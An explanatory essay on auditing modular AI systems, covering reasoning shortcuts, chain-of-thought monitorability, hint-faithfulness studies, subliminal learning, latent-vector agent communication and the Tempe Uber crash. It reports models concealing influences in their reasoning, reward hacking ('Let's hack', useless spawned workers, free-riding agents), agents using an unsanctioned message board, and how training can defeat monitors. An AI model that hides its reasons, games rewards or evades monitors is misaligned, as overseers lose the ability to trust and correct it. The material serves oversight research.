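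shortcuts = Π<sub>*y*</sub> *n*<sub>*y*</sub><sup>*n*<sub>*y*</sub></sup> − 1

where Π means multiplying the results for all the answers.

A small example is XOR, which takes two bits (zeros or ones) and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The lists (0,0) and (1,1) give 0, and (0,1) and (1,0) give 1, so there are 2<sup>2</sup> × 2<sup>2</sup> − 1 = 15 shortcuts. If the network has to process each bit separately, only one shortcut remains, which is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

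With three bits, the task is to say whether the number of ones is odd. Four lists of bits give each answer, which allows 4<sup>4</sup> × 4<sup>4</sup> − 1 = 65,535 shortcuts. Processing the bits separately removes all these shortcuts, because flipping all three bits also flips the answer.

In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic system on the three-bit task and collected 30 runs of each that fitted the training answers almost perfectly. Every run had learned a shortcut, but none did when the researchers made the systems process each bit separately. When the task was to add two handwritten digits, 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the system, learned a shortcut if the network processed both digits together, and none did if it processed them separately.

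The car has three concepts that can each be present or absent, which makes eight possible lists. Only one of them (green light, no red light, no pedestrian) means "go". The other seven mean "stop". The number of shortcuts is therefore

1<sup>1</sup> × 7<sup>7</sup> − 1 = 823,542

A network can confuse pedestrians with red lights and still stop the car when it should. Another network could output the same list, such as a red light and a pedestrian, for every scene in which the car should stop. For a more realistic driving task with 21 concepts, the number of functions that give the right answers for driving forward and stopping has nearly 700 digits.

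These figures are not the probability that training will produce a shortcut, since a network may find some functions much easier to learn than others. The researchers therefore also trained a system on about 16,000 frames of real driving. Its F1 score (out of 100) was 71.4 for actions but only 39.4 for concepts. When they also trained it on the correct concepts, its concept score rose to 60.5 and its action score fell slightly to 68.2. The concepts are evidently hard to recognise even with labels, but the improvement shows that the system could learn them much better than it did from the actions alone. For some actions, the version trained without concept labels gave every scene the same list of concepts.

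The count can be much larger if the rules are trained too, as with the forecaster that output 12 instead of 6. The survey calls these cases joint reasoning shortcuts. Labelling the concepts helps less in these cases, because a system can get the concepts right and still learn the wrong rules.

### Correct answers with unlimited concept error

A theorem by Yang and colleagues, which the survey explains, shows that even a very low error rate for answers does not in general limit how wrong the concepts can be.

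The theorem uses knowledge complexity, which is the average number of concept lists that the rules exclude for an answer, weighted by how often each answer occurs. In the driving example, "go" excludes seven of the eight lists, but "stop" excludes only one. If the two answers are equally common, the knowledge complexity is (7 + 1) / 2 = 4. The maximum is 7, which requires every answer in the data to leave only one possible list. If the knowledge complexity is below this maximum and the network can learn any function, there is a network whose answer error is zero while its concept error grows without limit.

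The error here is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network assigns to the true answer or the true list of concepts. With natural logarithms, a *p* of one half gives an error of 0.7, and one in a million gives 13.8. The error grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Suppose there is a pedestrian in the road and no red light. The network may assign more and more probability to a red light and no pedestrian. Its concept error keeps growing, but its answer error stays at zero because the car stops either way.

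"Unlimited" therefore describes how confidently the network can be wrong. The share of concepts it gets wrong cannot exceed 100%. That share reaches 100% in the two-bit task when a network reverses every bit, but the network still gets every answer right.

Like the count, the theorem shows that such networks exist, but not that training will find one. Still, it means nobody can infer good concepts from good answers without knowing something more about the task or the network.

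With more restrictions, accurate answers can guarantee accurate concepts. Wang and colleagues studied systems in which the same network reads each of *k* inputs separately. Their guarantee requires that if all the inputs contain the same concept, changing that concept in all of them changes the answer. Adding digits meets this condition, since two 3s make 6 and two 4s make 8. XOR does not, because two 0s and two 1s give the same answer. Under this condition, as the answer error *e* approaches zero, the concept error (now measured as the share of wrong concepts) is at most proportional to *e*<sup>1/*k*</sup>. With two inputs, dividing the answer error by 100 divides this upper bound by 10.

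### Remedies and their costs

The counting formula suggests that engineers can reduce the number of shortcuts by changing the rules, the data, what they train the network to do, or which functions it can learn.

| Remedy | How it helps | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Label the concepts | Corrects a wrong concept even if the answer is right | People have to label many examples |
| Add rules | Can separate concepts that the old rules treated alike | Needs expert knowledge, and some tasks have no rules to add |
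| Train on several tasks together | The concepts have to work for all of them | Needs more answers and a suitable choice of tasks |
| Make the network reconstruct the input from its concepts | Penalises merging different concepts | Does not prevent swaps, and is hard with complex images |
| Process each object separately | Prevents confusion between objects | The input must divide into separate objects |

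Labelling is the most direct remedy. In the driving example, seven lists mean "stop", and each one that the engineers label divides the number of possible functions by seven. Labelling six leaves seven functions, six of which are shortcuts, and labelling the seventh removes those shortcuts. But the number of lists doubles with every additional concept, so labelling them all soon becomes impractical. A flexible network may also learn the labelled lists correctly and still get the others wrong. Engineers could use a large general-purpose model to do the labelling, but that would add the model's mistakes.

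Requiring a network to reconstruct its input stops it from merging different scenes, because it could not recover the original scene afterwards. In the driving example, this leaves 7! = 5,040 functions, all but one of which are shortcuts that swap lists. In the two-bit task, a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 can still reconstruct its input.

Training a system on an additional task can make a component much better at the job its label names. When the researchers trained one system only to add a few pairs of handwritten digits, it scored 0 out of 100 for recognising the digits, but it scored 99.8 when they trained it to give both the sum and the product. The choice of task matters, however. In another example from the survey, asking a system for the sum and which digit is larger rules out one shortcut but leaves another.

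Processing objects separately works well for bits and digits, but in a street scene engineers would need another model to separate the lights and pedestrians first, and that model would make mistakes. Separate processing is also not enough if the training data leave out too many combinations. The researchers also trained systems to add digits using only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. Although the systems processed each digit separately, one scored 99.3 for sums and 0.2 for recognising digits.

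No remedy worked well on its own for any of the three systems in that experiment. Labelling just two of the ten digits, together with penalising a system for using some concepts much more than others, raised the digit-recognition score to 98.6 in one system and 88.0 in another. The third system, which had scored 99.3 for sums, reached only 41.5. It was the only one to give its answers through an additional trained layer, which probably made it more flexible.

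When engineers can't remove the shortcuts, they can look for them. One way is to train several networks that all give correct answers and compare their concepts. If one outputs "red light" where another outputs "pedestrian", correct answers are not enough to determine what these labels mean. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut. A method called bears trains networks to learn different shortcuts and reports low confidence in the concepts on which they disagree. Five to ten networks are enough in practice. If the rules are known, a separate program can estimate the number of shortcuts before anyone trains a network.

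The hospital would find a warning such as "unusual demand expected" harder to label than a price or a delivery date, because its staff may disagree about whether the warning was justified.

### Models that exchange English

The theory applies less directly to a planner and a checker that communicate in English. It assumes that a network starts with no link between a concept's name and its meaning. In the car's network, "red light" is only the name that engineers gave to one output, and training on "stop" and "go" has to supply the meaning. A language model has already learned how people use the words "red light" or "unapproved supplier". The survey suggests that this prior learning may act partly like labelling concepts and training on many tasks.

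If the hospital buys two finished models and connects them with ordinary code, it doesn't train them together, so a mistake in the final order doesn't change either model. The two therefore can't develop a private meaning for "over budget" or shift work from one to the other. Each may have shifted work or meanings during its own training, but not to suit the other.

The survey nevertheless warns that large models can fail to identify some basic visual concepts. Stein and colleagues asked language models to produce both the concepts and a program for solving a task. The models sometimes made up concepts that did not match the input, yet still achieved high accuracy. This resembles a reasoning shortcut, but it doesn't arise from ambiguity in a fixed set of rules, so the counting formula does not apply. Researchers have not yet extended the theory to such models.

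The protection is also weaker if developers train the models together after connecting them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a system in which a planning agent sets out the steps for a mathematics problem and a reasoning agent carries them out. The two exchange messages in English. Both agents are the same language model with different instructions, and training rewards them only for the final answer.

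As training went on, the reasoning agent did less and less. It often left its messages blank, or merely copied or summarised what the planning agent had written, so the planning agent did almost all of the reasoning. The researchers measured this by blocking the model's access to one message and recording how much its predictions for the next message changed. Before training, blocking either agent's messages changed the predictions substantially. Afterwards, blocking the reasoning agent's messages changed them much less. The system's score on a standard set of mathematics problems fell slightly, from 75.0% to 74.4%.

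Zhang and colleagues traced part of the cause to the training formula, which divided the training signal by the number of turns in the conversation. Each turn counted for a half in a two-turn conversation but only a sixth in a six-turn one. Given the same final reward, training therefore tended to favour choices that led to shorter conversations, and those with blank or copied messages were shorter in the early stages. Removing the division helped but did not solve the problem. Instructing the agents not to give trivial replies raised the score to 75.6%, although the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training. The researchers reduced the problem further by also rewarding messages for their influence on the next step and training the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work and start again when necessary.

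English did make the failure easier to notice. An auditor can see a blank message in the boundary record, whereas finding the failure in the dog-finding network would have required comparing its probabilities with the images. A fluent summary of the planning agent's work is harder to spot, because the auditor might mistake it for a second piece of reasoning unless they compared the two messages closely or tested whether the summary made any difference.

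*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of how developers train groups of language models, lists this kind of free-riding among five recurring failures. In another, a coordinating model earns a bonus for running several assistants in parallel and learns to start assistants that do no useful work. The survey also warns about training a model against a checker from the same family, because the two can drift together until the checker's verdict carries no information.

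The hospital would run this risk if it trained its planner and checker together to get more orders approved. The checker would keep its name and still give a reason with each approval, but it might no longer detect the planner's mistakes. One way to avoid this is to train the checker on something other than another model's opinion. CriticLean, a system for mathematics, uses a program that checks formal statements. Hospital staff could insert known mistakes into some orders and measure how many the checker catches, since no program can determine whether an order is sensible.

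## Whether the messages between language models report their reasoning

A message can mislead an auditor even when every word has its ordinary meaning. For example, the planner's explanation that Supplier B was cheapest was true, but price may not have been why the planner chose that supplier.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not. It illustrates incompleteness with earlier work by Matton and colleagues, who asked the older model GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man and Candidate B a 26-year-old woman. Across 100 trials, the model preferred B 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it preferred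 A 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited skills or age but never gender, and someone reading only one of them would have found nothing wrong.

An auditor doesn't always need a complete explanation. To find out whether the planner favours certain suppliers, the auditor only needs the text to contain some evidence of it. Researchers call this property monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) points out that it is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because a chain of thought can omit some causes of a model's behaviour and still help someone monitor the model.

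### Why written reasoning starts out readable

People can usually follow what current models write while they work. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the models' initial training on human text. Developers then reward reasoning models for correct final answers, whether or not people can understand the text that leads to them. Earlier experiments suggest that models trained this way can drift away from legible English, and developers are increasingly using this training.

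Rewarding only the final answer also has the advantage of not directly training the model to remove signs of misbehaviour from its reasoning. If developers also reward the reasoning for being short or looking harmless, the model may learn to leave those signs out while still misbehaving.

Training can affect the reasoning even when developers never score it. The same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answers to please people may change the reasoning too. Seeing the reasoning may also affect how people rate the answers. And if developers use a monitor to find faults in their training tasks, fix those faults and retrain, they may gradually select for models whose faults the monitor misses. Korbak and colleagues add that supervising the reasoning might make some models safer, and that nobody yet knows how much of each kind of training pressure is tolerable.

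Reward training can make reasoning easier to monitor, as it did for a small model in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026). The improvement was smaller when the training problems were hard or the responses were long.

Developers can also train models directly to produce readable reasoning. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) proposes rewarding a model when other models that read its reasoning, but not its answer, reach the same conclusion. This should make the reasoning easier to follow. But a reader told that B is cheapest would conclude that the hospital should buy from B, even if the planner had chosen B because of its position on the list. Agreement between the reader and the planner therefore does not show that the stated reason produced the choice.

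### Answering sub-questions separately

A modular design can limit what each call to a model takes into account. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether this makes the written reasoning more faithful. One of their questions was whether The Shins formed before Paramore. The model split it into two sub-questions, asking when each band formed. It answered each one in a separate context, without seeing the original question or the other sub-question. Finally, it received the answers, 1996 and 2004, and used them to answer the original question.

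The researchers compared this method with ordinary chain of thought and with a version in which the model wrote the sub-questions and answers in one continuous text. They gave 300 questions from each of four standard tests to a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3.

To test whether the model relied on its written reasoning, researchers inserted a mistake into one step, let the model continue from there, and checked whether the final answer changed. They also added a remark in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The model never mentioned this remark in the reasoning they examined, so any loss of accuracy was evidence that the remark had an influence the model didn't report.

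| Method | Correct answers | Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Sub-questions in one text | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Sub-questions answered separately | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Answering sub-questions in separate contexts gave the best results on both tests of faithfulness. When the model wrote the sub-questions in a single text, it relied more on what it had written but was also more easily swayed by the user's suggestion. The protection therefore seems to come from keeping the suggestion out of the separate contexts, not from the question-and-answer format.

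Answering the sub-questions separately lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with an ordinary chain of thought. The model answered 79.7% of questions correctly when it saw worked examples but wrote no reasoning, so the separate method kept only about a third of the benefit of written reasoning. Some sub-questions made no sense without the original question. In a further test, the correct answer in the worked examples was always "A", and the three methods were about equally resistant to that bias.

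The experiment tested one model, which is now old, on multiple-choice questions. The method also has a gap, because the model that chooses the sub-questions still has access to all the information. If that model is biased towards large suppliers, it could choose "Which supplier has the widest range?" as a sub-question, and separate calls would answer it accurately.

Luo and colleagues similarly object that the answer to each sub-question may still depend on something it doesn't mention. Their method changes the model's answer to match its explanation. The model first answers the question and explains its answer. A second model then deletes any facts in the question that the explanation did not cite. The first model answers the shortened question in a new context, so the deleted facts can no longer influence the new answer.

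The researchers tested the method on questions containing a remark that favoured one option. Without the method, Qwen3.5-9B named the remark as a reason in only 22.5% of the cases in which the remark had changed its answer, and Gemma-4-12B in 12.0%, after an adjustment for answers that changed by chance. The researchers also measured the correlation between each fact's influence on the answer and how often the explanations cited that fact. The method raised this correlation from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma.

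It works only if the second model correctly identifies and removes the uncited facts, and if the new explanation cites the same facts as the old one. When the planner cites only price and delivery time, the hospital could use it by deleting the suppliers' names and catalogue sizes from the offers, shuffling the list and asking again.

### How often models mention hints

Several groups have measured how often reasoning models fail to mention a known influence on their answers. They ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a statement that an expert believes the answer is C. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. In a 2025 study with six kinds of hint, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it switched, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

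*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts these results and describes a similar test on 12 reasoning models with published weights. All the hints pointed to wrong answers. In 41,832 runs on 498 questions, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and mentioned the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably have higher rates.

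These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young used more explicit hints and a broader standard for counting a mention, and the model may have changed. Classifying the same responses a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

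The kind of hint also mattered a great deal.

| What the hint claimed | Cases in which the reasoning mentioned it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gave this answer | 69.9% |
| The grading system expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

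The hospital should worry about the top row, because a supplier might well write, "You chose us last time." If this sentence changed 50 orders over a year and the planner mentioned it at the same rate as these models, an auditor who read all the reasoning would find only about 18 of those orders.

Young also searched the models' reasoning and final answers separately for words related to the hints. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information. But final answers are usually short, and a model may not give its reasons if it wasn't asked for them.

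Whatever its cause, this gap matters for modular systems because a planner might send the checker only a proposed order and a brief reason. The record of messages between them would then omit the chain of thought, where these models most often mentioned such influences. The hospital can avoid this by making the chain of thought one of the planner's declared outputs and storing it for the auditor. The checker doesn't have to see it.

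*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticizes hint tests, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer even though the hint played no part in reaching it. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint works as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. The stated reasons might then have contributed to the answer, even though the text never mentions the hint's influence on them. In the planner's case, price may have mattered, but the supplier's reminder may have made the planner more likely to generate reasons for choosing that supplier. An auditor could still learn something from the reasoning about how the planner compared prices, but could be misled about whether it was improperly influenced.

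Training can also widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers improved faithfulness only modestly, and that the improvement soon levelled off. When training instead taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

### Tasks that force reasoning into text

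Models can often answer a multiple-choice question without writing out their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish a model's tendency to reason in writing from its need to do so. They argue that hard tasks create this need, because a model has to use text as working memory when its reasoning exceeds the transformer's opaque serial depth. For example, a planner coordinating hundreds of deliveries over several months would have to write down intermediate results and read them again.

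A model that left out a result it needs would fail at the task, which is a better reason to trust the text than the model's habit of explaining itself. Models have also revealed a good deal in practice. For example, researchers have found reasoning such as "Let's hack" shortly before a model exploited a flaw in a test.

But a model that needs to write down some of its reasoning may not write down all of it. The text might contain the delivery dates while the preference among suppliers stays in the weights. Like the limit on depth, the argument doesn't cover harmful actions that take little reasoning, and it covers fewer tasks as models get better at reasoning without text.

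In 2025, Guan and colleagues devised tests to measure monitorability more directly. One model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. In some tests, the researchers change the first model's situation, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor judges whether this affected the result. In others, the monitor identifies which steps the model took on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether its output has a property that researchers can check, such as containing code that cheats on the program's tests.

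The score combines the share of real cases that the monitor detects with the share of innocent cases that it clears:

score = (true positive rate) × (true negative rate)

A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores zero because it clears none of the innocent ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from these tests on GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with monitors that saw different parts of each model's work. Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than Sol's. Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. Astra also left its chain of thought empty or nearly empty more often. Most of the gap disappeared when the researchers compared longer chains of thought of similar length.

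In two groups of tests, the reasoning still left out influences on the answers. In one group, which used health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning appeared to justify them independently of that opinion. Yet Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did. The reasoning was much more informative than the answers in Young's experiment, but here the answers sometimes contained what the reasoning lacked, so an auditor would want to read both.

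Monitors that saw only Astra's actions and final outputs did better than they had with Sol, although quirks in the tests caused some of that improvement. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse.

Models also seem to need written reasoning less. Astra could still do many more tasks than earlier models when OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in text. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant part of training graded the chain of thought directly. If so, a model can become harder to monitor even when developers avoid such grading. If later models show similar declines, OpenAI expects that it would soon be much less confident that its current monitoring could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is studying alternatives, including monitors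 that examine a model's internal activity.

### Subliminal learning

Text can also change a model in ways that nobody could predict by reading it. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained on another model's output can acquire traits never mentioned in that output, which they called subliminal learning.

In the basic experiment by Cloud and colleagues, the researchers give one model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of owls, through instructions or extra training. The teacher continues lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982", and a filter discards any response that refers to the trait. The researchers then train a student, which starts as a copy of the original model, on the remaining numbers. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it outputs "owl" more often than a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait. They also found the effect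 when the teacher produced computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait was a harmful tendency.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment and extended it to actors and politicians. Each student was trained on 10,000 responses. In the most striking case, a student built on Qwen2.5-7B and trained on numbers from a teacher instructed to love Donald Trump named him as its favourite politician about 78% of the time, compared with about 0.06% for a control student.

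The effect was generally weaker when teachers wrote chess moves instead of numbers, and almost absent in the model Ministral-8B. When the teacher's favourite animal was the elephant, dog or tiger, the Qwen students became less likely to name it. Training on the animal numbers also reduced the share of the Qwen students' responses that were valid answers to the question, from 99% to about half.

The researchers also looked for the preference in the numbers, using a simple classifier to distinguish those written by a teacher model that preferred pandas from ordinary ones. The classifier scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

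Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain the effect. Suppose a teacher and a student start from the same weights, and a small amount of training changes the teacher's weights by δ. Let the matrix *J* describe how much each weight affects the outputs used to train the student, such as numbers. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*δ. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by η*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*δ, where η is the size of the step. To compare the directions of the two changes, we multiply them together:

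δ · (η*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*δ) = η|*J*δ|² ≥ 0

The result is a square, so it can't be negative. The student may move partly in the teacher's direction or at a right angle to it, but never away from it, whatever the training data are about.

A model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how training on another model's numbers can pass on a preference. Suppose the model's output on the number task is *a* + *b*, while *b* alone determines how strongly it favours owls. Training the teacher to favour owls raises its *b* by 1, which also raises its number output by 1. A student trained to match this output will raise both weights by one half, so its preference for owls also grows by one half, although its training involved only numbers. If the student were a different kind of model, in which the preference depended on *b* − *a*, the same training would leave the preference unchanged.

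The theorem covers only one small training step, while real training takes many. Cloud and colleagues also found no transfer between models with different starting weights, which suggested that a shared starting model might be necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since shown in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that transfer can happen without one, though sharing one makes a large difference. They trained small models on number lists under many settings and counted the runs in which a student's preference was stronger than in any control student.

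| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

To examine what carries the preference, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists in some experiments with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These lists produced 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to a training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights, but Tang and colleagues also found the effect in a Pythia model when they trained all of its weights.

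The effect also occurs with meaningful text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) trained student models on ordinary text paraphrased by a teacher model with a preference for a certain animal. The students' preference for that animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, and it rose even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. Checking that each paraphrase was accurate would not have prevented this.

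In all these experiments, the student's weights changed during training. The hospital's checker has fixed weights, so it can't acquire the planner's preferences in this way by reading its messages. The risk would arise if the hospital used its boundary record to train a cheaper planner. Suppose the old planner favours one supplier, and staff train the new one only on the old planner's notes about stock levels, which mention no suppliers. If both planners are built on the same base model, the new one could still acquire the preference, even though nobody could find it in the notes. The auditor therefore needs to know which model wrote the training data, and should test the new planner's choices as well as reading the data.

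### Agents that exchange internal vectors

Developers also have a practical reason to stop using text between components. The sending model has to write each message one token at a time, and the receiving model has to process all those tokens again. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that agents can avoid much of this work by passing on their internal activity directly as vectors, which are long lists of numbers.

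*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, LatentMAS. In one version, four agents work in turn as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Each agent feeds its internal activity back into itself, as in COCONUT, after adjusting it to resemble ordinary input. After up to 80 of these steps, it passes its cache of intermediate results to the next agent, which continues as if it had done the earlier work itself. Only the solver writes text, and the method requires no further training.

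In tests on nine sets of questions and programming problems, LatentMAS ran about four times as fast as agents that exchanged text and produced 70.8% to 83.7% fewer output tokens. Accuracy improved by up to 14.6%, but on one set of fairly easy science questions, a small Qwen model improved from 96.4% to 98.6% and a larger one fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Both used about 76% fewer tokens.

Vectors can also hold more information than words. When a model picks one token, it discards most of the detail in its last layer. Under an assumption about how models represent ideas, Zou and colleagues calculate that expressing one internal step of a small Qwen model in text could take about 236 tokens. This is a theoretical capacity, and nobody has shown that agents use all of it.

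Other groups are making the exchange even faster. *LatCom* (2026) compresses the vectors from several agents and removes what they have in common, which made a system 2.46 times as fast as LatentMAS at similar accuracy. Its developers train the compressor to produce output that the receiving model can use, and nothing in that training makes the output readable to people. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of this research, counts 18 main methods.

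If the hospital's planner and checker communicated in this way, the auditor could no longer read the boundary record, and hidden computation could continue from one component to the next. If each of the four agents in LatentMAS took 80 internal steps, the first three would take 240 steps before the system produced any readable text. The hospital would also find it harder to replace one component with another company's model, because LatentMAS joins the caches layer by layer. Buyers therefore have a commercial reason to insist on text, apart from any concern about safety.

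Even a requirement that agents communicate in text covers only the channels the designers know about. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that, in a July 2026 evaluation, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

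## What can be established without opening a component

Messages between components can be useful even if they reveal nothing about a model's reasoning. People can use them to identify which component made a mistake, and ordinary code can block a dangerous message before anything acts on it. Together, these uses make the strongest case for modular design because neither requires looking inside a model.

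### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator in the driver's seat was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and could follow the system's mistakes almost second by second because the system worked in stages and recorded the results.

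Radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) detected objects around the vehicle. Perception software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The next stage predicted each object's path from its class and past positions. The system then planned how to steer and brake.

| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
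|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the test vehicle's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the test vehicle's lane |

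The woman was walking across the road, but the system kept predicting that she would stay still or move along the next lane. The investigators traced this to a written rule that made the software discard an object's past positions whenever its classification changed. Her past positions would have shown something moving across the lanes, however the system classified it. The designers had also made no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber's test vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times and their operators reported occasionally meeting such pedestrians.

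The log also showed why the vehicle didn't brake hard. When the system recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before the vehicle hit her at 39 mph, it could no longer steer around her, and stopping in time would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had programmed the system to wait one second in such cases, so that a false alarm wouldn't make the vehicle brake violently. After that second, it was still too late to avoid a collision within the braking limit, and the software was programmed to respond by sounding an alert and slowing down gradually rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

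Uber later fixed these problems without having to explain the classifications. The updated software kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and could brake hard to make a crash less severe. Uber also phased out the one-second wait.

The log doesn't show why the perception software classified the woman as a vehicle, then as "other", then as a bicycle. In one passage, the NTSB attributes the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to a design that ignored pedestrians outside crosswalks. In another, it states that the system could identify pedestrians, and remarks that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system. Neither passage explains the changing classifications. The investigators could trace this fault to perception, but they explained only the faults in the later stages, where people had written the rules.

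Investigators also used records to check the operator's account. She said in an interview that she had been using the system's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log contained no alerts or entries from that time, and other records showed that her phone had been streaming video for the whole trip. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system, and it listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Investigators could explain how the software failed from the module logs alone, but not why the operator didn't step in.

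### Driving systems trained end to end

The investigators could read the classifications because Uber's system had a separate stage that produced them. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes how developers have since moved towards training one network to do the whole job. The British company Wayve trains a single model for the entire driving task, and Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end design. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the company had used explicit modules because they were "so much easier to debug", but had found it very hard to write human values into code.

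If a vehicle of this kind hit someone, its log might contain only the sensor data and the steering and braking commands. Engineers can also train the same network to list the objects it detects, as researchers at Waymo did with an experimental model called EMMA. But the list and the planned route are separate outputs, so a pedestrian could appear in the list without having affected the route.

Waymo's commercial vehicles have three large modules. One quickly locates objects by combining data from cameras, lidar and radar. Another, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. The third uses their outputs to predict what other road users will do and plan a route. Waymo trains all three together. As Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out, "end-to-end" describes how developers train a system, so a system can be end-to-end and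 still have modules.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes modules that exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning emerges in training, and produce readable descriptions of objects and the road. The embeddings carry richer information, while other software can use the descriptions to check the system as it drives. A separate layer in the vehicle verifies each planned route.

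Waymo defends its modular design mainly by saying that it has to demonstrate that its vehicles are safe. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that a single network makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. If engineers know what was in a scene, they can check whether the first module found all of it without also having to judge the vehicle's driving.

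Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the company had tried purely end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its safety standard. His *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026) bases the company's approach on that experience. The more than 200 million miles are good evidence about the safety of the whole system, but they do not separate the modules' contribution from that of the sensors, maps and years of testing.

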